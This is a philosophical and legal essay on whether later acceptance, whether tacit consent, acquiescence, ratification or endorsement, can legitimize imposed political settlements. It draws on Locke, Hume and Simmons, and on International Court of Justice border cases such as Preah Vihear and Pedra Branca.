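# Tacit consent and later ratification of imposed political settlements

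## What later acceptance is supposed to do

A political settlement is a basic order meant to last, such as a constitution, a regime or a border. Many settlements were imposed, that is, put in force without prior authorization from the people they would govern. A good number of these later won wide acceptance, and lawyers, philosophers and governments have often argued that this acceptance makes up for the missing authorization.

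The question of later acceptance has come up many times. Conventions in the American states approved the Constitution of 1787, though its drafters had been authorized only to revise the Articles of Confederation. After the Civil War, Southern legislatures ratified the Fourteenth Amendment under a federal statute that kept their states out of Congress until they did. In the 1930s and 1940s, American voters kept re-electing Franklin Roosevelt, whose New Deal had enlarged federal power without a formal amendment. Allied occupiers shaped the constitutions that West Germany and Japan adopted after the Second World War. Judges in several countries have had to rule on whether a government that seized power in a coup had become the lawful one. International courts have treated a state's long silence about a border as acceptance of it. Someone may one day use advanced AI to help impose a settlement,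 then point to the contentment of the people living under it.

### The repainted house

Suppose you come home from a month away and find that a contractor you never hired has painted your white house green. He has wronged you, since it was your house and he didn't ask. You might then say nothing, move back in, pay the bill he left, or tell the neighbours you are glad. All of these look like acceptance, and the contractor will be tempted to call any of them consent.

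Consent is narrower than that. It is a voluntary, informed act by which someone gives another a right to do what would otherwise wrong them. The legal scholar Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, describes it as a communicative act that alters the moral rights and duties two people have towards each other, and adds that it has legal force only under sufficient freedom, knowledge and competence. (How much counts as sufficient is a question on which writers disagree a good deal.)

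If you say nothing, the contractor has only your acquiescence, meaning that you have not resisted or objected. You may be busy, frightened of him, or unaware that you could complain. In international law, "acquiescence" means silence that counts as acceptance, but the ordinary sense doesn't imply acceptance. Moving back in adds little, because you live there and would have done so whatever colour the walls were. John Locke, however, thought that merely using what a government provides amounts to consent to its rule.

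Silence can be consent in the right setting. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who ends a board meeting by announcing that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, with attendance mandatory. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The chairman thereby gains a right to reschedule the meeting, and the members gain a duty to attend. Their silence counts as consent because everyone knows that he is asking for their agreement, knows how to object and until when, and can object easily without dire consequences. This is tacit consent, which is real consent given by conduct or silence instead of words. On Simmons's account, it binds just as much as spoken consent.

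Suppose the contractor knocks on your door, says he would like to treat the painting as a job you ordered at a price he names, and asks whether you object. You understand him and could easily say no, but you don't answer. This is much closer to tacit consent than mere silence was. It is still a weaker case than the chairman's, because a board has an established practice of treating silence as agreement, while you and the contractor don't.

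Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, draws the line elsewhere. He defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, and argues that on this definition it can become a key part of a theory of legitimacy. But this leaves very little difference between tacit consent and acquiescence. Someone who keeps quiet out of fear or ignorance also fails to dissent, so the definition needs further conditions to exclude them, and those conditions would look a lot like Simmons's.

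Ratification is an express act that approves something already done or drafted. You ratify a contractor's paint job if you write "approved" on the bill and sign it. Agency law has detailed rules for such approvals when one person has acted in another's name. You can ratify something without consenting to it, for example if you sign because the contractor is standing in the doorway with a crowbar.

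Paying a builder for work you didn't authorize doesn't by itself show that you approve of it. You may pay to make him go away, or because it seems unfair that he should be out of pocket for work that raised the value of your house. Courts have long recognized that last reason as a separate ground for payment, so a person can owe money for work without having agreed to it. The Scottish Court of Session's *Laing v The Lord Chief Baron* (1753) concerned a wright hired to repair a house and expressly warned to preserve an old stucco ceiling. The report of the case gives the rule that an agent who exceeds his instructions, or even acts against them, can recover his expenses if the work profited his employer.

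That leaves being glad, or endorsement, which is a favourable attitude towards something, whether or not it amounts to consent. Simmons warns that "consent" can mean only approval, and that in this attitudinal sense it has no bearing on anybody's rights or obligations. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, gives the example of a prankster who throws your bag into the river, where it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You can be glad about how things turned out and still demand payment for the ruined bag. People can also consent without endorsing, as when they agree to go to a friend's favourite restaurant but want to go to their own. Chwang treats giving up the claim to compensation as the mark of consent after the act. A homeowner who loves the green but still sues the contractor has therefore endorsed the result without consenting to it.

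All of this concerns actual consent, which a person gives at a particular time. Nobody gives hypothetical consent, which is only what people would agree to under specified conditions.

### The right to rule and the fact of being accepted

Just as the contractor lacked your permission, an imposed government lacks legitimacy, the moral right to rule, at least at first. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, describes this as a right to make law within tolerable moral limits, to coerce people into complying with it and, more controversially, to have them obey. Acceptance, by contrast, is a social fact about what people believe and how they behave, which a pollster could in principle measure.

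Acceptance of a regime is easy to confuse with its right to rule because social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when its participants believed in it, and he cared about such belief because it produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. *Two concepts of constitutional legitimacy* (Harel and Shinar, 2022) makes the same distinction for constitutions. Sociological legitimacy concerns whether people regard a constitution as binding, and normative legitimacy concerns whether they ought to. A regime that claims the right to rule and meets with enough acquiescence to be effective has what philosophers call de facto authority, whether or not it has the right it claims.

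*Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, rejects passive acceptance as a basis for authority. Others come close to equating acceptance with legitimacy. The note cites the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon, for example, for the view that what ultimately matters today is that nearly everyone accepts the American Constitution as valid law. Simmons objects more generally that if favourable attitudes were enough, a state could acquire the right to rule by misleading or indoctrinating its subjects, or because they were stupid.

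The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes a middle position, that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of its subjects' beliefs. This requires more than popularity. Simmons's worry remains, though, because the rulers may have produced those beliefs. The fact that subjects accept a settlement therefore doesn't establish, without further argument, that the rulers have a right to rule.

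### Authorization, cure and evidence

Defenders of imposed settlements have three such arguments available, and they often run them together.

One possible role of later acceptance is to authorize rule from then on. In the house case, you might hire the contractor to touch up the paint every spring while suing him over the original job. His later visits are rightful because you asked for them, but the first remains a trespass. Hiring him is also poor evidence that green was a good choice, since you may dislike the colour and hire him only because nobody else can match it.

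The political version has respectable precedents. John Rawls found two kinds of consent in Locke. One founds a political authority, and the other, which he called "joining consent", is part of the continuing assessment of a regime. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers* leaves room for something similar on democratic grounds. A constitution without a democratic founding can still qualify if it lets the living exercise their own power to remake it. Neither idea requires anyone to claim that the founding was proper.

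Retroactive cure is the much bolder claim that later approval makes the original act rightful, and not only the rule that follows it. Suppose you tell the contractor that you won't hold the painting against him and want no compensation, but that you find the green hideous and he must never come back. If cure is possible at all, this is an example of it. You have authorized nothing for the future and given no sign that the work was good.

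Criminal courts in Britain and America almost never accept later consent as a defence. Witmer-Rich discusses a rare exception, *Holsey v. State*, a 1908 Georgia case about a man who had ridden another man's mule without permission. The owner let him choose between a whipping and paying for the animal. He paid, but the state prosecuted him anyway. The appeal court threw out the conviction because the owner had given "ex post facto consent", but it confined the ruling to private property wrongs that involve no crime against society or good morals. That limit makes the case a weak precedent for excusing someone who has imposed a constitution on a whole country.

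Chwang disagrees and argues that consent after the act can have the same moral force as consent before it. In both cases, he thinks, consent has this force because the person does not mind, in the sense of giving up any claim to redress. He tentatively suggests calling the later kind "forgiveness". That name fits poorly with the idea of cure, since we normally forgive people for things they did wrong. If later consent is forgiveness, your waiver removes your complaint against the contractor but leaves his act as wrongful as it was.

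Later acceptance might also serve as evidence that the order is good. After living with the green for a year, you may find that it suits the house and the street. You can think so and still refuse to hire the contractor or drop your claim. Your opinion deserves weight because, as Witmer-Rich points out, a person's view of a film is worth little before seeing it and most some time afterwards. If consent matters because each person is the best judge of their own interests, which was John Stuart Mill's view, then approval with hindsight should count for a great deal. But if consent matters because it leaves the choice with the person whose life it is, hindsight comes too late, since liking the colour now doesn't mean that you chose it.

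How far evidence of this kind supports a right to rule depends on where that right comes from. Simmons argues that showing a state is good to have justifies it, but that only actual consent gives it authority over any particular person. Harel and Shinar describe a rival tradition in which a constitution is legitimate because its content is just or wise. On this view, the evidence bears directly on legitimacy, but a just order was already legitimate before anyone accepted it, so later acceptance only helps people recognize that legitimacy.

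### The five tests

Acceptance can serve any of these purposes only if it meets five conditions. The person giving it must know what is being accepted, be free to refuse, show acceptance clearly, and have the right to give it. The acceptance must also be independent of the act being approved.

Knowledge matters because permission covers only what the person giving it understands it to cover. If a contractor hides that he used lead paint, your approval covers an ordinary paint job, not the one he did. The person must also realize that someone is asking for agreement, so a board member who is asleep does not consent by staying silent.

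Agreement reveals something about a person's will only if they could have refused without unbearable consequences. In Simmons's example, the chairman asks anyone who objects to signal it "by lopping off his arm at the elbow", and nobody would read the silence that follows as agreement. But silence still counts as consent if members keep quiet because they are nervous of the chairman or afraid that he might not give them a lift to the station. Simmons is unsure whether coerced consent is non-binding or not consent at all, but he sees that the distinction makes no practical difference, because it creates no obligation either way.

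Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* argues that consent must be observable, because the other party has to be able to tell whether they have permission before they act on it. In politics, this requirement excludes much of what might be taken for consent. Simmons thinks that voting, which theorists often treat as consent to the whole system, is not normally consent, because the average voter takes part with little awareness and no intention of consenting to anything. He allows that some acts bind people as if they had consented. Someone who joins a game of baseball may have to accept the umpire's calls, but that duty rests on something like fairness to the other players. Observability matters much less where acceptance serves only as evidence, since even a private diary entry could provide it.

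Only the person whose right is at stake can waive it. Your neighbour's liking for the green does not excuse the contractor. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers* raises this objection to the ratification of the American Constitution, which excluded enslaved people, women and Native Americans from a decision that would bind them. If you sell the house to somebody who loves the colour, the buyer can hire the contractor for next spring, but cannot forgive him on your behalf for wronging you. A later generation is in the buyer's position. It may be able to authorize a political order for itself, but it seems to have no standing to cure a wrong done to people now dead.

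Later acceptance has the most difficulty meeting the test of independence. If the paint gave off a vapour that made whoever lived in the house fond of green, your approval would be an effect of the contractor's act, so he could not cite it as a judgement on that act, or even as evidence. In a milder and common version of this problem, people come to prefer what they have because they can get nothing else. Chwang accepts that consent produced by brainwashing is void, whether it comes before or after the deed, but he does not want to condemn ordinary upbringing, in which parents restrict children and also instil the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions. He objects to influences that bypass a person's own reasoning, but leaves open exactly which influences do this.

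## Tacit consent through residence and use of benefits

Almost everyone who comes under an imposed settlement keeps living in the same place, using the roads and obeying most of the laws. If that counts as consent, a new government has to do very little to become legitimate, since most people will stay where they are. John Locke is usually cited for the idea that residence and use of benefits amount to consent, but his text supports the legitimacy of imposed governments much less than people tend to assume.

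### Locke's highway

In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke starts from the claim that nobody comes under political power except by their own consent. A father can bind himself but not his children, who grow up to be as free as he was. Each person therefore has to consent separately on coming of age, and Locke thinks people overlook this consent because they never give it as a group. James Madison later relied on tacit assent to explain how one generation's laws could hold for the next.

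Hardly anyone makes an express promise to obey a government, so Locke infers consent from people's use of the country. He argues that anyone who has possessions in a government's territory, or enjoys any part of it, tacitly consents to obey its laws. Owning land counts, as do lodging for a week, "travelling freely on the highway", and ultimately just being in the territory.

According to this argument, the founders of a commonwealth put themselves and their land under its jurisdiction when they joined it. The land stays under that jurisdiction when it changes hands, much as a house may come with a neighbour's right of way across the garden. Anyone who inherits the land, buys it or walks over it must therefore submit to the government.

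Tacit consent binds a person only while he enjoys the benefits that imply it, so a landowner who has consented only tacitly can sell his land, leave, and join another commonwealth or start one on empty land. Someone who has consented expressly remains a subject for life, unless the government dissolves or a public act releases him. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, sees no good reason for this difference, since people could expressly agree to something less permanent.

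Tacit consent also doesn't make anyone a member. A foreigner who lives quietly in England all his life must obey English law, but Locke compares him to a guest who stays for a while with a family and follows the rules of the house. Only an express promise makes a member. Taken literally, this puts most native-born people in the foreigner's position, because they have never promised anything. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* lists naturalized citizens as the most notable exceptions, with officials and soldiers who swear oaths as possible others. (Locke isn't quite consistent here. A few sections earlier, he had described a son who takes up his father's land as becoming a member by doing so.)

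### Conquered peoples

The argument from land works only if the founders consented to the government. Where an army imposed the government, no founder voluntarily put land under its jurisdiction, so the heirs do not inherit the land on condition that they obey it.

Locke draws much the same conclusion in his chapter on conquest. A robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner at knifepoint to sign over his estate gains no title to it, and neither does a conqueror with an unjust cause. Extorted promises don't give the conqueror a right either, just as a thief with a pistol gains no right to a purse when the victim hands it over himself. Even a conqueror with a just cause gains power only over those who joined in the unjust war against him, and none over their children.

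Locke tests this on the Greek Christians, who had lived under Ottoman rule for more than two centuries when he wrote. He holds that they had never freely consented to it and could justly throw off the "Turkish yoke" whenever they got the chance, even though they had lodged in Ottoman towns and travelled Ottoman highways, which counts as consent under the earlier passage. No one may suppose that such a people consents until it has full liberty to choose its government and governors, or at least lives under standing laws to which it or its representatives have freely agreed. Its property must also be secure. Similarly, a home-grown usurper and his successors have no title, Locke writes, until the people "are both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented".

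The two chapters are consistent only if using the roads counts as consent to a government that is already lawful. The highway passage therefore cannot give an imposed settlement its authority, and anyone who quotes it in the settlement's defence must first show that the authority came from somewhere else. Locke does allow the people to make an imposed government legitimate by consenting to it, but only from that point on, because the power they confirm in the usurper is one he has "till then usurped".

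A defender of imposed orders might find more support in Locke's passage on early societies, where he imagines a father's rule passing to his eldest son until everyone had acquiesced and "time seemed to have confirmed it". But nobody had conquered these families, and Locke stresses that the rule was so easy and equal that it offended no one.

Mack, in *The Essential John Locke*, thinks consent doesn't explain why people must obey even a lawful government. Suppose a guest takes off all her clothes in your living room, and you tell her to dress or leave. You may set that condition because the house is yours, whether or not she agrees that you may. Likewise, if a state has jurisdiction over its territory, that jurisdiction explains why people there must obey, and their supposed consent adds nothing to the explanation. But the jurisdiction itself came from an agreement among ancestors, who on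 Locke's own principles can't bind their descendants.

Mack would instead base the duty to obey on everyone's existing duty to respect other people's rights, which good laws spell out and enforce. He makes an exception for taxes, because on Lockean principles nobody owes money for protection they never asked for. People could therefore owe obedience to an imposed government from its first day, to the extent that its laws were good, and their later acceptance would add nothing.

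### Hume and the man carried aboard asleep

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume argues that almost every government on record began in usurpation or conquest, and that consent is missing even from the governments people admire. He includes the English settlement of 1689, which Locke had defended. Hume notes that a majority of seven hundred men changed the succession to the crown for nearly ten million people. He doesn't doubt that most of the ten million acquiesced willingly, but nobody gave them a choice, and the authorities punished anyone who refused to submit.

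Hume first objects that those people could have consented afterwards by staying only if they thought the matter depended on their choice. Most people born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to treat their staying as a decision. It therefore fails the first of the five tests, knowledge.

Hume's second and more famous reply is that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. We might as well say that a man consents to a ship captain's rule by remaining on board, though someone carried him there asleep and he would drown if he left. Some rulers have even forbidden people to leave. Under Tiberius, it was a crime for a Roman knight to have tried to flee to the Parthians. Hume allows that a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws comes nearest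 to real tacit consent, but that foreigner, unlike the peasant, could have lived elsewhere.

Hume's third case, less often quoted, bears more directly on imposed settlements. A usurper banishes the royal family and keeps such discipline for ten or a dozen years that the people, though they hate him, never rebel or even murmur. Then the old prince returns with a foreign army, and they receive him with joy. The people lived under both men in the same way, so if residence showed consent to the prince, it would also show consent to the usurper. Residence therefore can't be a clear sign of consent to either man.

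The ship example needs care because having no good alternative doesn't always cancel an agreement. Class notes from Pomona College set it beside a passage from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, in which a dangerously wounded man must keep his promise to pay a surgeon, but a man who promises money to a robber need not. Hume explains the difference by public convenience. Wounded people benefit if surgeons can rely on being paid, while only robbers benefit if robbers can. It also seems to matter that the robber created the danger, while the surgeon found the man already wounded. The rulers of an imposed settlement are usually more like the robber. They made refusal impossible, and treating the resulting compliance as consent would reward others for doing the same. The case is harder when an occupier ends a civil war it didn't start.

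Dietrich responds that Hume has shown only that hardly any existing state meets the standard of consent, which is no reason to drop the standard. That seems right as a reply to Hume's examples of the ship and the usurper. But Hume also argued that governments don't need consent in the first place.

### Time and habit

Hume says people obey a new government mostly from fear and necessity, and its rulers watch jealously for signs of revolt. These difficulties gradually fade, and the nation comes to see a family it once considered usurpers or foreign conquerors as its lawful princes. People may then willingly consent to a prince's rule, but they do so "because they think, that, from long possession, he has acquired a title". They already believe in the title when they consent, so their consent can't be its source.

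Hume argues that people should obey governments because society could not survive otherwise. Locke's followers answer that people have promised to obey, but they can justify keeping promises only by saying that society could not survive without that either, so the promise adds nothing to the argument. This establishes a duty to obey some government, but not which one. To settle that, Hume relies on long possession, because disputes about titles are endless and revolutions are bloody. He compares government to land and houses, which must all have passed through fraud or injustice at some time, and nobody could live with an inquiry that traced their ownership back that far.

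This is a serious argument for leaving old settlements alone, and it doesn't pretend that anyone agreed to them. It is weaker as an account of how they become legitimate. The need for order is a reason to obey whoever can keep it, and a competent usurper may manage that within a month. To explain why another century of rule adds legitimacy, Hume has to appeal to people's changed opinion of their rulers. That opinion is endorsement, and the rulers may have produced it themselves. A government that censored all mention of the old dynasty would presumably gain its right to rule sooner. Long rule also doesn't always win people over, as Hume's own history shows. The house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, and support for its rivals seemed to grow daily.

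Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists, and he denied only that it existed very often.

### The chairman's five conditions

Simmons makes Hume's complaint more precise. In the board meeting from the previous section, the members' silence after "Any objections?" was real consent because it met five conditions that Simmons lists. The same conditions can be used to test whether citizens' actions count as consent.

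| Condition | Staying in the country | Using the roads | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear that consent is in question, and the person knows it | No. Nobody asks, and few people think of staying as an answer | No. Drivers are only trying to get somewhere | Rarely. The ballot asks who should hold office |
| There is a reasonable period for objecting, and a known way to do it | No period, and no recognized way | Neither | There is a polling day, but usually no way to reject the system |
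| It is clear when the time for objecting ends | No | No | The polls close, but only on the choice between candidates |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | No. It means emigrating | No. It means never going out | Abstaining is easy, but officials don't treat it as an objection |
| Objecting doesn't cost the person dearly | Often fails. Home, family and friends stay behind | Fails for anyone with a job | Usually holds in a free country |

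Voting is the most plausible sign of tacit consent, because people in a free country can abstain without losing much. But the winner governs abstainers too, so abstaining has no effect as a refusal of consent. The political theorist John Plamenatz held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons disagrees, though he allows that special arrangements could make voting a sign of consent.

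Simmons rejects one popular objection to the residence theory, which is that spies, gangsters and revolutionaries also live in the country, and it would be ludicrous to say that they consent to a government they are trying to bring down. He replies that a person can consent to what he opposes, just as he can make a promise he doesn't intend to keep. On this view, neither the gangster nor his law-abiding neighbour has consented, because nobody has asked them whether they do.

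Simmons thinks Locke's highway example is partly right. Roads come with police, courts and defence, and a person who takes the whole package may owe something in return, out of fairness or gratitude. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Simmons quotes, thought that people in a cooperative scheme owe this duty to the other members who have kept the rules. If so, a woman in an occupied city may owe it to her neighbours to pay her share of the water rates, but paying doesn't give the occupier a right to rule her.

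### Pitkin's complaint

Hanna Pitkin's "Obligation and Consent" (1965) raises a different problem, which Simmons summarizes before attacking. If everything we do in a country counts as consent, why would Locke make so much of consent? People living under the worst tyranny would have consented to it, yet he denies that anyone can owe a tyranny obedience. Pitkin concludes that tacit consent, for Locke, is consent only to the terms of the original contract, which he thought self-evident. On this reading, a government has authority if it stays within those terms, so its authority depends on its quality and hardly at all on what residents do.

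Simmons replies by imagining that you make a friend two promises, one to help him commit a murder and one to give him half a year's income. Only the second creates an obligation, but it does so because you promised, not because giving money away is good. In the same way, Locke could hold both that consent is the sole source of the duty to obey and that it has no force when the government is a tyranny. Simmons himself is less strict, and thinks people can sometimes bind themselves even to an unjust government, as they can by a promise to a villain.

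The reply makes Locke consistent but does little else. If every resident of every country has consented, consent can't distinguish a legitimate government from an illegitimate one, and only the quality of the government again varies. Both writers also assume that Locke always treats residence as consent, which is hard to reconcile with what he says about the Greeks. It seems more natural to read him as denying that living under conquest is consent at all, though perhaps he thought the Greeks had consented but not freely. On the first reading, the puzzle about tyranny mostly disappears for governments that began by force.

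### What the defenders save

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as a lawyer might, treating tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. On this reading, travelling on the highway doesn't constitute consent, but we may assume that the traveller has consented unless there is evidence against it. Davis accepts that this theory fails all four criteria philosophers commonly set for an account of the duty to obey the law, and would weaken those criteria.

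This spares Locke the absurd conclusion that people can consent unknowingly by buying a house. It also explains the case of the Greeks, since conquest strongly rebuts the presumption of consent. For the same reason, it gives an imposed settlement very little support. The history of the imposition is evidence against the presumption, and residents would need somewhere to contest it without being arrested. Davis also takes express consent to arise chiefly from seeking to vote, which would produce many more full members than oaths do. That works less well just after an imposition, when some people will register in order to vote the new order out.

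Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends the stronger claim that most residents of liberal democracies really have consented. He begins with a notice at a port terminal in Barbados that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to a search. He walked in to reach the town, without intending to consent to anything, yet he had plainly agreed to be searched. So consent doesn't require an intention to consent.

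Most residents have never seen a sign, but Puryear argues that they should know what staying means, because they understand that they submit to another country's laws when they travel there and can easily infer that they do the same by remaining at home. But a traveller can expect the local police to enforce the law without consenting to it. He would expect much the same of a gang that controlled the district, and he wouldn't be consenting to the gang. The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a stricter definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, on which people consent only if they act in the belief that they are changing what someone else may do. The Barbados case would meet this definition, but a resident who has never thought of staying in this way would not have consented, however obvious the inference.

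On freedom, Puryear borrows another example from Locke. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He can't leave, but he doesn't want to, so he stays voluntarily. Puryear thinks most Americans are in the same position. He guesses that fewer than one in ten would rather live elsewhere and can't. He concedes that those people don't consent by staying, and that neither does anyone whose wish to stay comes from brainwashing or oppressive conditioning.

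Puryear's argument is a good answer to the ship example, at least for passengers who like the voyage. It does less for a settlement imposed on people where they already lived. A farmer who loves his valley will want to stay after a foreign army annexes it, and by this test he stays voluntarily. But he stays because he loves the valley, as he did before the army came. The sign in Barbados also worked because the port authorities were entitled to set terms for entering their terminal. If the contractor who painted your house green put up a notice saying that anyone who slept there accepted his bill, you could read and understand it, sleep there willingly and still owe him nothing. The argument may strengthen the authority of a state that already has some right to set terms, but it can't create that right.

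By Puryear's account, other defenders, including Michael Walzer, Harry Beran and Bernard Boxill, hold that existing states need reform before they can claim authority by consent. The oldest model of an arrangement that would produce consent is in Plato's *Crito*, where the laws of Athens tell Socrates that any Athenian who dislikes them on reaching manhood may take his property and go wherever he likes. The political theorist Joseph Tussman argued that if people were formally given this choice, staying would be a sign of consent even if emigrating were unpleasant, because they would still have an alternative.

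Simmons agrees that such a procedure could meet his first three conditions, and that the state could help poor people to move. He doubts that it could meet the last two, because most people value their home, family and friends above everything else and can't take them along when they leave. This is true even of people who live under a tyranny.

The reformers successfully defend the idea that an imposed settlement could earn consent later by offering a real choice, but emigration is a poor way to offer it. A resident who objects by leaving loses his home without changing the settlement, whereas a board member who objects keeps his seat and may stop the change. The state could instead let people register a refusal and remain, but if it taxed and policed the refusers exactly as before, few would bother to register, and everyone else's silence would mean very little. For that silence to count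 as consent, refusing would have to change what the state may do to the person who refuses.

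## When a state's silence counts as acceptance

A government that objects to its neighbour's map preserves its claim to the land, and objecting takes little more than a letter. International lawyers are therefore willing to infer acceptance from a state's silence. They call this inferred acceptance acquiescence, and judges have used it to settle borders that colonial powers drew.

### From silence to acceptance

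By default, a state's silence has no legal meaning. In *State Silence as Acceptance*, the international lawyer Azaria (2024) uses court decisions to identify when it can amount to acceptance. Her research project found that the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, considered silence in 26 per cent of its decisions in the 1950s and 89 per cent in the 2000s.

Suppose a state publishes a map that puts a neighbour's valley on its own side of the border. The neighbour's silence counts against it only if the map makes a definite legal claim and the state that published it sticks to that claim. Kenya argued that Somalia had accepted a sea boundary along a line of latitude, but Kenya's own laws and a filing with a UN commission contradicted the claim, so the Court held in 2021 that Somalia had not needed to answer. The claim must also affect the silent state's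 rights, so a country on another continent can ignore the map without giving anything up.

A state's silence counts as acceptance only if the state knew of the claim or should have known. Silence about a police post kept secret in disputed territory doesn't count, but the claimant doesn't have to send formal notice. In a 1951 case about Norwegian fishing waters, the International Court of Justice held that Britain, a maritime power with large fishing interests in the North Sea, could not have been ignorant of a Norwegian decree of 1869.

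The neighbour must also be able to respond. Somalia had no fully working government between 1991 and 2005, and the Court took this into account. It made no such allowance for Siam, which lacked the experts to draw its own maps. Azaria, however, thinks this kind of weakness could affect what a state ought to have known. Finally, a reasonable time must pass, and no court has fixed how long that is.

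In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of experts that codifies international law, adopted two sets of non-binding conclusions under which a state's silence can count as acceptance. The first concerns custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as law. Failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that states accept it as law, if they were able to react and "the circumstances called for some reaction". The second applies a similar rule to how parties carry out a treaty. Azaria complains that the Commission never explained which circumstances call for a reaction. Britain wanted to add the word "manifestly", so that no state would accept a practice inadvertently, and the Czech Republic objected to counting silence at all.

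These conditions resemble the ones Simmons sets for his silent board members, except that the chairman asked for objections and made clear when the time for them had ended. Some treaties also provide for objections and set a deadline for them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state generally has twelve months to object to another party's reservation, after which its silence counts as acceptance. Outside such arrangements, a government may not learn that it had a deadline until a judgment decades later finds that it objected too late or not at all.

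How long a state must stay silent also depends on the other conditions, according to *State silence in international law* (Azaria, 2026). A shorter silence is enough when a claim is clear, consistent and widespread, because the states it affects are more likely to know about it and have more reason to reply. A vague or inconsistent claim requires a longer silence. The United States said nothing for almost five years about Canadian permits to explore Georges Bank, off the Atlantic coast, but in 1984 the Court thought that silence too short. In a dispute over a temple, two years were apparently enough, probably because the claim was made in a map delivered to the other government.

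### The temple of Preah Vihear

The leading decision on silence about a border is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Cambodia v. Thailand)* (1962). The temple stands on a cliff between the two countries. In 1904 France, which then ruled Cambodia as a protectorate, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that the frontier there would follow the watershed. A joint commission was to fix the exact line. Siam had too few surveyors, so it asked French officers to draw the maps. By the time they finished, in late 1907, the commission had stopped meeting, so it never approved the maps. Their map of the area put the temple in Cambodia.

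France delivered fifty sets of the maps to Siam in 1908. The Siamese interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies for his provincial governors, and nobody objected to the maps. In 1930 the prince, by then head of the Royal Institute, visited the temple, where a French official received him with the French flag flying. He later sent the official photographs of the visit. Thailand's own survey of 1934–35 found that the map departed from the watershed, yet in 1937 its survey department published a map that still showed the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 a commission with three neutral members met in Washington to hear Thai complaints about the frontier. Thailand raised several other areas but not the temple area. It first questioned the map in talks with Cambodia in 1958.

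The Court found for Cambodia by nine votes to three. It agreed with Thailand that the map had no binding force when the French drew it, but held that Siam had accepted it by its conduct in 1908 and 1909. Siam could not plead a mistake, since anyone who looked at the map could see where it placed the temple. The Court did not decide where the watershed ran. It reasoned that two countries that fix a frontier want it to be final, which it would not be if either could reopen it whenever a surveyor found an error.

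Siam clearly knew about the map, but it is less clear that it was free to refuse it. French gunboats had forced their way up the river to Bangkok in 1893, and Siam had lost a great deal of territory to France since then. Prince Damrong's daughter, who went with him to the temple, later explained that a protest would only have given the French an excuse to take more territory. Judge Percy Spender, one of the three dissenters, thought it unjust to hold the Siam of that period to the standards of a European power. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo* closely examines whether the map had the character of a treaty.

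The majority gave no weight to Thailand's fear of France. Its case looks weakest for 1908, when it said the acceptance occurred, and much stronger for 1947, when Thailand was before neutral commissioners and already complaining about other parts of the border.

### Acquiescence and estoppel

The judges in the temple case also reasoned that even if Siam had never accepted the map, Thailand could no longer deny accepting it, because it had enjoyed a stable frontier for fifty years and France and Cambodia had relied on its apparent acceptance. This is estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on an impression it has given when another party has relied on that impression to its detriment.

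The legal scholar Hugh Thirlway, whom Azaria quotes, distinguishes acquiescence from estoppel in much this way. A state that claims acquiescence asserts that the other state did accept. A state that claims estoppel allows that the other may not have accepted, but argues that it behaved as though it had and is bound by that behavior. For example, suppose you see a contractor getting ready to paint your house and return his wave, and he then spends a week's wages on green paint. You may not have agreed to anything, but it would be unfair to let him finish and then tell him that he should have known you objected.

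Estoppel may be the more honest ground for many old settlements, because it doesn't require anyone to pretend there was an agreement. But it protects only those who relied on an impression the other side gave them. A conqueror who silences objections has created that impression himself, so his reliance on it deserves little sympathy.

### The lighthouse on Pedra Branca

Pedra Branca is a tiny island at the entrance to the Straits of Singapore. The British built a lighthouse there around 1850, and it takes up nearly all the ground. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that the island had belonged to the Sultanate of Johor, now part of Malaysia, before the British started building, but had since passed to Singapore.

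Most of the evidence came from after 1953. That year Singapore's colonial secretary asked Johor whether it had leased, granted or ceded the island, and a senior Johor official replied that his government "does not claim ownership of Pedra Branca". Over the next three decades Singapore investigated shipwrecks nearby, required Malaysian officials to get permission to visit, installed military communications equipment and advertised for firms to enlarge the island. Malaysia made no formal claim until about 1980. The Court rejected estoppel because Singapore had not acted in reliance on Johor's reply. It referred instead to tacit agreement, acquiescence and a "convergent evolution" of the two states' positions, without choosing between them.

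In *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Simma and Abraham* (2008), the judges accepted most of the Court's legal principles but thought it had misapplied them. They agreed that silence can count as acceptance, but only where "words would have been necessary". In their view, any lighthouse operator would investigate wrecks and control visits, so Malaysia had no reason to see either as a claim to the island. The Court could not establish whether Malaysia knew about the military equipment. The remaining conduct was minor and sporadic, and most of it dated from the last few years before 1980.

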